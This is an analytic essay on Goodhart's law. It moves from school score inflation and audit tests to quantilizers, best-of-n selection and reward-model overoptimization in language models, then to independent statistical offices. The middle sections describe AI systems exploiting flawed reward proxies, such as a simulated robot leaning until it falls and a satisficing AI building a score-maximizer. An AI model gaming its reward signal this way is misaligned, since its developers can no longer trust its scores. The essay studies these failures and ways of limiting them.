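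Two further checks make the result more convincing. Pupils might have done badly on the old test because it did not count, so the researchers gave another sample a parallel form of Test B, which did not count either. The results were within one month of the official ones. The old test might also have covered different content, so the researchers wrote a test that matched Test B and the district's curriculum in content but used other kinds of question, including open-ended ones. Since such questions tend to be harder for everyone, they calibrated the test in two other districts. Pupils still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on the district's test.

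The evidence for reading is weaker in other ways too. Reading scores fell by eight months when the district changed tests and hardly recovered, and pupils who took both tests in 1990 got the same median grade equivalent on each. Inflation also varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in maths on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower.

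### Kentucky

Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s, with money for schools whose scores rose and sanctions for those whose scores did not. The results soon looked excellent. In 1998 Koretz and Sheila Barron compared them with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country and that schools rarely prepare for.

Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose a lot on the state test but not on NAEP. In maths, the state's gains on NAEP were about a quarter as large as those on its own test. They were also similar to gains in other states, so the new system may not have caused even those. Kentucky had partly modelled its test on NAEP's frameworks, so differences in content are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

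Kentucky's teachers seem to have known this. Those surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?* (Barker, 2019) reports that almost three-quarters of principals encouraged teachers "a great deal" to focus on what the test was likely to include.

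The warning reached people who could act on it. Kentucky's legislature had commissioned a panel of five experts, who concluded in 1995 that the gains were exaggerated and that the tests were unfit for their intended uses. Education Week (1995) quotes the state's education commissioner, Thomas Boysen, as taking "strong exception" to the finding about gains. An audit test can reveal inflated scores, but the officials who receive the result have often been taking credit for those scores.

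Koretz sat on that panel and led much of the other research, so these findings are less independent than they look. But other researchers have found similar discrepancies. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) examined the Texas state test, which showed the gap between white and minority pupils shrinking fast. According to Barker, the gap on NAEP was large and growing slightly. Koretz told Barker that several American studies have found gains three to six times as large as they should be.

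### Alternative explanations

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that the Texas result is unsurprising, because Texas had aligned its test with its own curriculum and pupils would naturally improve more on it than on a general national test. The objection's strength depends on what the state claims. If Texas claims only that pupils have learned more of its curriculum, a smaller gain on NAEP does not refute it, but if it claims that the racial gap in maths has narrowed, some of the narrowing should show up on another reasonable maths test. Alignment also doesn't stop inflation within the curriculum, as Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, because even a perfectly aligned test samples only some of the curriculum, and teachers can learn which parts.

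In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps, a more radical critic, blames score inflation on lax security rather than high stakes. Lake Wobegon is a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician, discovered that every American state was reporting above-average scores for its elementary pupils. Schools could give these tests themselves, look at the questions in advance and use the same form year after year. Nearly all the tests were low-stakes in Phelps's sense, because no law attached consequences to the results. Cannell reported that exams with legal consequences had much tighter security and no score inflation.

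This is weak evidence that stakes are harmless, because Cannell gave no scores for the well-guarded exams. The other tests also involved pressure. Phelps himself says that administrators used the scores to advertise their own performance, so they had a motive to inflate them, and lax security gave them the opportunity.

Phelps also ran a regression on the 20 states with enough data. Neither test security nor the rotation of questions had a significant effect on his measure of inflation, which gives little support to his theory. He replies that some states may have described the security of a different test. High stakes were associated with slightly less inflation, but the association was not significant at the 5% level. The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score. This is partly an artefact of his method, which subtracts a state's NAEP advantage from its other scores and so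 gives states with high NAEP scores a larger deduction.

Phelps's criticisms of the 1991 study are better. It covered one district, the results were preliminary, and nobody can replicate it while the tests remain secret. He asks why pupils should do equally well on two tests with different content, especially after four years in which the curriculum may have changed. The specially written test removes much of this concern, since it matched the current curriculum and still produced a gap of seven months. He finds it odd that pupils did as well on the parallel form, which didn't count, as on the official test, and suspects that the official one had no real stakes either. But the official test could have mattered a great deal to teachers even if it didn't matter to the eight-year-olds who took it.

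He also cites a review that found coaching for the SAT, the American college admissions test, raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal part and 0.16 in the maths part. A short commercial course is very different from a year of lessons built around a test, but these small gains suggest that tricks alone cannot explain gaps as large as Kentucky's. He also cites the economist John Bishop, who found that pupils in places with high-stakes graduation exams did better on other tests that had no stakes. So rewards can produce real learning, and an audit test can confirm a real gain as well as expose a false one.

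### Hiding the audit inside the test

Separate audit tests have practical weaknesses. NAEP covers only three grades, and not every year. An audit test may use a different scale, cover somewhat different content, or exclude different pupils. Older pupils in particular may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. A constant lack of effort matters less when researchers compare trends, but effort can change over time.

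Koretz and Béguin propose putting the audit inside the rewarded test, in what they call a self-monitoring assessment. Most questions would be the usual kind. A few would either cover important content that the test normally leaves out or ask about familiar content in an unfamiliar way. For example, a question on Pythagoras's theorem could have an answer that is not a whole number. Pupils would answer both kinds in the same sitting, with the same reason to try.

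Suppose that over three years pupils gain 0.40 standard deviations on the routine questions and 0.10 on the audit questions. The share of the gain that does not generalise is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.10}{0.40} = 75\% .$$

Pupils may really have learned the routine material, so this does not mean that three-quarters of the gain is fake. The estimate could also be too low, because practice on routine questions may help a little with the audit questions. If each gain has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the share runs from about half to all of the gain.

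The calculation needs a starting point from before anyone prepared, which is hard to get. Testing agencies repeat some questions from year to year so that they can tell whether pupils have improved or the questions have become easier. Suppose 60% of pupils answer the repeated questions correctly in the first year and 70% in the third, and the whole difference comes from coaching. The agency will conclude that pupils have improved. If pupils then do badly on a new audit question, the agency will conclude that the question is hard, because it has already built the inflation of the first three years into its scale.

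Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same audit questions every year from the start | A baseline from before anyone prepared | Designers must guess how teachers will prepare, and teachers may come to know the questions |
| Several sets from the start, in rotation | The same baseline, with more surprise | Many more questions to write |
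| New audit questions after a few years | Designers can aim at tricks that teachers actually use | No measure of earlier inflation, only comparisons between schools |
| One set from the start and another later | Baseline and aim together | More space on the test |
| Later questions, with calibration on pupils elsewhere | A baseline even for a late start | Expensive, and the other pupils have little reason to take part or try hard |

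Comparing schools can be useful even without a baseline. Koretz and Barron had already done this in Kentucky, where the state reused some of its test questions. In three of four maths comparisons, new questions were somewhat harder relative to reused ones in the schools with the biggest gains than in other schools, as one would expect if the schools with the biggest gains had prepared for the old questions. Koretz and Barron found no such pattern in reading.

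The first three trials of the full idea took place in New York, in maths tests for three grades. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tested whether audit questions could detect inflation that earlier research had documented. In many of the trials they could. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty, and to whether a pupil had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before. Schools have most reason to coach these pupils, since a few extra points will bring them up to "Proficient". But a number of comparisons found no inflation, and the researchers call for more work on how to design audit questions. The biases in the trials mostly made inflation harder to find, so these results are not strong evidence that there was none.

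The gap is also a very noisy measure for an individual pupil. If the two parts of a test have equal variances, reliabilities $r_x$ and $r_y$, and correlation $r_{xy}$, then the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_x + r_y) - r_{xy}}{1 - r_{xy}} .$$

A long routine part might have a reliability of 0.9 and a short audit part 0.6. If their correlation is 0.7, the difference between a pupil's two scores has a reliability of only about 0.17, so about five-sixths of the variation in that difference is noise. Averages over thousands of pupils can still be informative, but nobody should punish a teacher because of the gap in one class.

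### What new questions cost

Koretz and Béguin think it is impractical to make the whole test unpredictable. Somebody would have to write and try out a huge number of questions, and without repeated questions it would be difficult to compare one year with another. A small audit section keeps most of the comparability and needs far fewer new questions, though these still become less useful as they are reused. A government that wants proof of success has to wait until at least the second round of testing, because nobody can calculate an audited gain before then.

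The research was fairly cheap. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011) lists a federal grant of $1,564,713 over five years, which also covered work on data from Texas and Massachusetts. New York's education department supplied data and let the researchers try out their questions. Even so, no state appears to have made self-monitoring assessments a permanent part of its tests.

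Incentives are probably a bigger obstacle to adopting audit questions than money. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in the system wants the largest possible gains, and in the short run audit questions can only lower the reported gains or leave them unchanged. A state that adopted them alone would look worse than its neighbours. Koretz and Béguin conclude that adoption would take a change of policy or a third party with no stake in the scores.

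### An audit question about forced labour

A moral progress indicator could have audit questions too. For example, a government might receive aid for reducing forced labour, measured by a yearly survey that asks workers in brick kilns whether they owe their employer money. Officials might respond with reallocation, sending all their inspectors to the kilns and neglecting farms and private homes. Or they might use coaching, advising kiln owners to call the debts "advances" so that workers truthfully answer no.

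In the rotating design, before anyone announces the reward, an outside body would measure a dozen other signs of forced labour, such as whether domestic workers keep their own passports and whether fishing crews are free to leave the boat in port. It would keep the list secret, and each year it would draw one item by lot and measure it again. If after three years debt bondage in the kilns had fallen by 40%, but the share of domestic workers whose employer holds their passport had fallen by only 10%, the kiln figure would be a poor guide to forced labour in general.

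It might still be accurate for the kilns. To check, the surveyors could ask kiln workers a differently worded question, such as what would happen if they tried to leave tomorrow. If far fewer workers report a debt than before, but just as many say someone would stop them from leaving, the improvement is probably only in the wording.

Both comparisons are harder to interpret than they would be in a school. When the stakes are low, pupils who are good at one part of maths tend to be good at the others, so a sudden divergence is suspicious. It is much less clear whether conditions in kilns and private homes normally improve together, and the outside body would need several years of data from before the reward was introduced to find out. Secrecy also creates a moral problem that doesn't arise in a maths test. Surveyors who discover that an employer has locked up a maid's passport cannot decently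 leave her there to protect the baseline, but if they help her, officials may work out what was on the list.

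## Limiting how hard an indicator is pursued

An audit question reveals inflation of an indicator only after it has happened. A government or developer can also try to prevent inflation by pursuing the indicator less hard. People usually choose an indicator because it tracks the goal in the situations they have seen, and pursuing it gently mostly keeps them within those situations. A ministry that wants a small fall in forced labour can send out a few more inspectors, but one that needs a large fall by next year is more likely to be tempted to teach kiln owners to call debts "advances".

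This argument has exceptions. If faking a result is easier than achieving it, even mild pressure will lead people to fake it first, as when a teacher alters grades. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues, describes four ways true quality can change as pressure on a proxy grows: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. It also gives an example of a harmless error, in which a proxy is too high by the same amount for every option. The proxy still ranks the options correctly, so no amount of pressure on it does any damage. Pressure is dangerous when the errors are largest for the options the proxy scores highest.

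### Satisficers and quantilizers

Satisficing means seeking a result that is good enough instead of the highest attainable. A satisficing ministry might decide that 90% of kiln workers should be free of debt to their employer, and adopt the first policy it expects to reach that level. This limits how high the score has to go but not how the ministry raises it, so the ministry could still reach 90% by bribing the surveyors. A satisficing AI system might build a second system that maximizes the score, since this is an effective way to reach almost any level.

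Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a more precise version of the idea. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour, such as how likely a human official would be to take it. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the quantilizer ranks these actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If officials hardly ever bribe surveyors, the quantilizer probably won't either, however well bribery scores. Language models make the proposal more concrete because they already assign probabilities to what people write. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from such a model, conditional on a high score.

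Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under ordinary behaviour and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the lower-scoring actions and scales up the probability of the rest by $1/q$, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that the proxy fails to count, then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q} .$$

With $q = 0.05$ and an ordinary expected harm of 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. If the harm is a disaster that ordinary behaviour causes one time in a hundred, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in five. The risk reaches this limit only if every harmful action scores in the top 5%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 0.01. The bound is useful because nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

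A smaller $q$ gives a higher score and a weaker guarantee. The figures below assume normally distributed scores and the same ordinary harm of 0.01.

| Fraction $q$ | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average score by about half and multiplies the bound by ten.

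AI developers often use a cruder method called best-of-$n$, in which they generate $n$ answers with a model and keep the highest-scoring one. This has a similar guarantee, because the harm from one answer cannot exceed the total harm from all $n$, which on average is $n$ times the ordinary harm. The best of 20 therefore has the same cap on harm as the top 5%, but a slightly lower average score (1.9 instead of 2.1). Taylor showed that no strategy with the same cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

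The guarantee is weaker when an agent makes many choices. Suppose a fraud takes three steps, and ordinary officials take each one independently one time in a hundred, so they complete the fraud one time in a million. A quantilizer that picks each step separately at $q = 0.05$ could take each with probability 0.2 and complete the fraud eight times in a thousand, 8,000 times as often. Choosing the whole plan at once would restore the limit of 20 times the ordinary rate, but estimating how likely an ordinary official is to follow a whole plan is much harder.

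Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Without this limit, ordinary behaviour might look harmless on average only because the large benefits of some low-scoring actions offset the severe harms of some high-scoring ones. A quantilizer would drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

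Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed scores. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so an agent that maximized it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, and they beat the maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, they did substantially better only in Hopper, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two games. This is decent evidence that quantilizers avoid the worst exploits of a bad score, but weak evidence that they improve much on ordinary behaviour.

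### When more pressure makes things worse

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied when harder selection starts to hurt. Again writing the measure as $M = G + \varepsilon$, they find that the answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. Very large errors almost never occur when errors are normally distributed (a light tail), but they occur occasionally when errors follow a power law (a heavy tail).

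Suppose $G$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and someone finds an option with a score of 10. The option could be very good, with $G = 5$ and an error of 5, or average, with $G = 0$ and an error of 10. If the errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the very good option is about 70 billion times as likely as the average one, because one value of 10 is far less likely than two values of 5. If the probability density of the error instead falls with the fourth power of its size, the average option is about 17,000 times as likely as the very good one, so an extreme score is mostly a sign of an extreme error.

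Moderate selection can still help when errors have heavy tails, because a moderately high score usually reflects a good option. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, which has a bounded goal and power-law errors, the expected value of the goal rises as selection gets stronger, then falls sharply to what choosing at random would give. Selection can do unlimited harm only if the errors depend on the goal and have their heaviest tails where the goal is worst. This seems a realistic worry for moral indicators, since a government that runs labour camps has more to hide, and more power to hide it, than one with a few negligent employers.

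Even when an indicator correlates highly with the goal, selecting too strictly on it can be unsafe. Under a rough rule that El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 makes it unsafe to select more strictly than the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 allows selection of the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit also depends heavily on the shape of the distributions. In two of their examples, the errors have a standard deviation 1/256 that of the goal. Stricter selection becomes counterproductive at around the top 1% when the goal is bounded, but only at about the top one in four million when the goal has a power-law tail.

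*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes of selecting ever more strongly on a proxy. In the best case, the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum. In the benign form, the proxy and the goal stop being correlated among the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum, as happens with normally distributed errors. In the weak form, the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

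They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In their heavy-tailed example, bad options tend to have large errors, and the expected goal among options scoring above $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a somewhat lighter tail. Doubling $m$ divides the expected goal by 4 if $b = 3$ and by 16 if $b = 5$. Because the expected goal falls faster with the lighter tail in this example, even knowing how heavy the tail is would not tell a developer how much pressure is safe.

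Feedback can produce the same kind of reversal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already consumed. The measure of satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but it underestimated this drift. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest measured satisfaction (61,099) had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, but an AI system that influences its users' moral views and is graded by those users could create a similar feedback loop.

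*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity. The paper argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would take a mathematical description of the true goal, and a developer who had one would not need a proxy. This is a good reason for caution. The further claim that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default is harder to establish, since ignorance of the tails doesn't show that they are bad. The same ignorance also makes it hard to say where the limit should be. A developer needs some information about the goal from outside the proxy, such as from an audit measure, to choose a limit that isn't arbitrary.

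### Curves of true against proxy reward

Researchers can see when further optimization starts to lower the true reward if they build an experiment in which they know that reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, a setup that the later ensemble experiments copied. As they optimized a language model, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

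They measured pressure by how far the optimized model $\pi$ had moved from the original model $\pi_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and its square root $d$:

$$KL = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}, \qquad d = \sqrt{KL} .$$

For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely fitted two formulas, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

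$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is roughly the initial benefit of optimization, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ therefore peaks halfway to the distance at which its whole gain is lost, and reinforcement learning about 37% of the way to its own such distance.

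For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at 1, with about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 10,000 gives 0.81, slightly less than the 0.83 from choosing the best of 10. With these numbers, overshooting the peak moderately sacrifices little of the gain, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer who can only guess where the peak is.

A bigger language model did not help much. The larger model that Gao and colleagues tested gained less from optimization, but its gap between proxy and gold score was very similar, and its gold score peaked at a similar distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on only two model sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly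 on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

Developers commonly limit optimisation pressure by penalising KL divergence from the original model, but this works badly if the proxy's errors have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that a model can have an arbitrarily high proxy score and a low true reward while staying close to the original. Suppose the original model gives a certain nonsensical answer one time in a million, and its proxy score is mistakenly a million points. Giving that answer 1% of the time adds about 10,000 points to the average score, with a divergence of only about 0.08. By comparison, choosing the best of ten answers has a divergence of 1.4. A quantilizer with $q = 0.05$ would give the nonsensical answer at most 20 times in a million, because it caps the increase in each answer's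 probability instead of limiting the average change.

More recent experiments connect the safe amount of pressure to the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 family, on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the true gain $\Delta$ from optimization satisfies

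$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}} ,$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, more pressure cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimization.

In the experiments, the highest gain rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, even when noise had changed a third of the labels. This growth is very slow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 29%, so a developer who collects a hundred times as many human judgements can safely optimize only somewhat harder. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted a model's existing answers and did not train the model itself, so it is not yet known whether the law holds in full training.

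*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection on models that control robots. An imperfect verifier scored 75 candidate actions, and the robot picked one at random, with better chances for higher scores. Moderately soft selection did better than always taking the top-scored action. With no selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and moderately soft selection raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

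There is also a theoretical reason to limit how hard an indicator is pursued. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a suitable restraint to best-of-$n$ is equivalent to maximizing the score under the worst errors the proxy might have.

Building a better proxy is only a partial substitute for limiting how hard it is pursued. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before giving a score do better on validation tests, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when a language model trains against them. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the one before. A proxy's accuracy when nobody is optimizing for it is therefore a poor guide to how hard it can be pursued before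 it becomes unreliable.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy. They represent each way of behaving as a point in space, and the proxy and the true reward as two directions with an angle $\theta$ between them. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the proxy at first raises the true reward too. Eventually the agent reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along it, which may lower the true reward.

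Suppose the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy direction. The true reward is certain to rise if $\varphi + \theta$ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ is the step's proxy gain as a share of what an unobstructed step of the same length would gain, the agent should stop once that share falls below $\sin\theta$. This threshold is 50% if the proxy could be off by 30 degrees, and 17% if it could be off by 10 degrees.

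The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments, which used small artificial environments such as grids and random networks of states. The stopping rule prevented every fall. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might decline, when the actual one would usually have kept rising. The loss was smaller for more accurate proxies. The rule also needs an upper bound on $\theta$, and a developer who sets the bound too low may get no protection. For a moral indicator, setting the bound requires knowing how far the indicator could be from moral progress, which is usually in dispute.

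### Pass marks and waiting times

Governments often limit the pressure on an indicator by setting a threshold and giving no extra reward for exceeding it. This changes people's efforts, as it has in schools and hospitals.

Under No Child Left Behind, the American school law signed in 2002, schools were judged by the share of their pupils who reached a pass mark. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that reading and maths scores in Chicago rose under the law among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. They found the same pattern after a similar reform by the district in 1996.

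Suppose a school wants more pupils to reach a pass mark. Each pupil's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, and extra teaching adds 5 points. For a pupil who averages 5 points below the mark, the teaching raises the chance of passing from 31% to 50%. For a pupil who averages 30 points below, it raises the chance by only half a percentage point, so the school gains almost forty times as much from helping the first pupil. The threshold removes the pressure to raise strong pupils' scores, as intended, but concentrates the pressure on pupils near the mark. Paying for every pupil's progress would remove this distortion, but it would also remove the limit on how hard the school pursues higher scores.

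The English target for emergency departments worked better. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours, which the government lowered to 95% in 2010. Besides the ambulance queues and renamed stretchers, the target produced a conspicuous bunching of departures just before the four-hour limit. The bunching shows that staff were responding to the limit, but not that patients were worse off.

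In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the bunching to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. They concluded that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. It also led doctors to admit more patients to hospital, which is costly and may sometimes have been a way to end the recorded wait. These estimates depend on a guess about how waits would otherwise have been distributed, but they are good evidence that a target can distort decisions and still do more good than harm.

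Both thresholds give people the least reason to help those furthest from meeting them, such as a pupil with no realistic chance of passing or a patient who has already waited five hours. A threshold for forced labour would probably do the same. A government that had to get below, say, five victims per thousand workers would start with the workers easiest to free, and might never get to a maid whose employer has locked her in. The overall figure would be accurate but would not show who had been left out. An inspector could see this by looking at each group's results separately.

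### What restraint costs

Limiting how hard an indicator is pursued can mean giving up real improvement. Suppose the goal and the indicator's error are both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking at random from the top 5% of options gives an expected goal about 1.5 standard deviations above average, while taking the best of 1,000 gives about 2.3. The more cautious choice gives up over a third of the gain and prevents no decline, because harder selection doesn't lower the expected goal when errors are normal. With heavy-tailed errors, caution might prevent the loss of the entire gain. A developer seldom knows which kind of error it faces, and a cautious one may lose customers to rivals who optimize harder.

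The other drawback is conservatism, which is more troubling for moral progress. If the base distribution is ordinary conduct, a reform that was rare in its day has a low probability, so the cap that limits unprecedented harms also limits unprecedented reforms. Suppose a quantilizer advised an eighteenth-century government, and one in 10,000 of the measures such a government would ordinarily adopt was the abolition of slavery. With $q = 0.05$, the quantilizer would choose abolition at most 20 times in 10,000, even if abolition had the highest score of all. To give abolition an even chance, $q$ would have to be 0.0002 or less, which would raise the bound on harm to at least 5,000 times the ordinary level.

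The guarantee also offers less protection in such a society. It limits harm to 20 times that of ordinary conduct, but ordinary conduct included the slave trade. Nothing would steer a quantilizer away from slave trading unless the proxy penalized it.

The best reply is that the limit applies to what an agent does because of a proxy, not to what it may propose. Arguing for abolition was much more common than enacting it, since pamphlets, sermons and petitions came long before the laws. If one in 50 ordinary contributions to public debate had argued for abolition, a quantilizer choosing what to say could do so up to 40% of the time at $q = 0.05$. People could then judge the argument for themselves, and once some had acted on it, abolition would be a more ordinary action in the next round. A drastic measure that only the indicator supports also warrants caution, because when errors have heavy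 tails, an extremely high score is more likely to reflect an error than an unusually good action.

This reply is fairly convincing for AI systems, whose developers would have no good way to tell in advance whether a drastic action was an abolition or an atrocity. It is weaker where the debate excludes the victims or where hardly anyone has thought of the reform yet, because then few people even make the argument. The victims also continue to suffer while people deliberate.

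## Giving the measurement to an independent body

Limiting the pressure on an indicator doesn't help if somebody makes the number up. If the ministry that earns aid for reducing forced labour also runs the survey, it can reach any threshold by editing the results. The usual remedy is a rule that whoever is judged by a number should not produce it. Police forces break this rule when they record the crimes by which their chiefs are judged. The World Bank broke a version of it with its Doing Business index, because the staff who compiled it answered to managers who cared about the results.

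An honest ministry also gains from the rule, because a reported reduction becomes more credible. Suppose that 30% of ministries reduce forced labour and all of them report it. If 60% of the others also report a reduction, a reported reduction is real only 42% of the time ($0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6)$). If an independent office instead reports every real reduction and wrongly reports one for only 5% of the other ministries, a reported reduction is real 90% of the time.

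### What protects a statistical office

An office can be independent on paper and still do what the government wants. Four arrangements make this less likely:

- Appointment and dismissal rules, such as a fixed term and a short list of grounds for removal, mean that an unwelcome figure is not a reason to replace the chief statistician.
- A release calendar fixed in advance stops a minister from holding back a bad figure until after an election, or at least makes the delay obvious.
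- Published methods let outsiders repeat the calculation and notice when somebody changes it.
- A separate budget, preferably settled for several years, makes it harder to punish the office by cancelling a survey.

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), which the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994, cover only some of the safeguards an independent body needs. They require agencies to choose their methods on professional grounds and explain them, and they entitle agencies to comment when people misuse the figures. They contain no rule about who may dismiss a chief statistician, when agencies must publish figures or who sets the budget. The resolution leaves such guarantees to each country's laws and institutions.

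Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, for example, created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister, and required it to write a code of practice and assess official statistics against it. But the Act let ministers keep control of the rules on who could see figures before publication. Early access gives ministers time to prepare a flattering explanation, though it doesn't let them alter the figures. The Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access in 2017.

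### Argentina's missing inflation

In January 2007, when inflation was politically embarrassing, Argentina's government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. Many economists suspected that the official figures published after that were false. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) tested this with prices that a program collected every day from supermarket websites.

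He first checked that the method worked elsewhere. Between October 2007 and March 2011, average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00% in online prices and 3.19% in the comparable official figures. In Venezuela, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% officially. The figures for Brazil and Colombia also matched closely. In Argentina, however, the online figure was 20.14% and the official one 8.38%. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while its official index rose by 35%.

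The Argentine data came mainly from one supermarket chain in Buenos Aires, so the gap between official and online inflation might have reflected the sample rather than manipulation. Cavallo repeated the comparison with a second supermarket that had richer customers, then with only goods under price controls, then with the 45 goods in the official basket for measuring extreme poverty. The gap remained each time. The official series also rose and fell at the same times as the online one, and a third of online inflation reproduced it best. Cavallo suggests that officials found it easier to change the total, which only a handful of people saw, than thousands of individual prices.

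Statisticians can also look for tampering in the digits. Under Benford's law, numbers in many naturally occurring series have leading digit $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, so about 30% begin with 1. *Tampering with inflation data* found that Argentina's official inflation figures for 2006–2015 broke this pattern, and that no other series in its sample looked suspicious in the same way. Rounding could be another explanation. The test would also miss some manipulation, because a series that follows Benford's law still follows it after someone divides every number by three.

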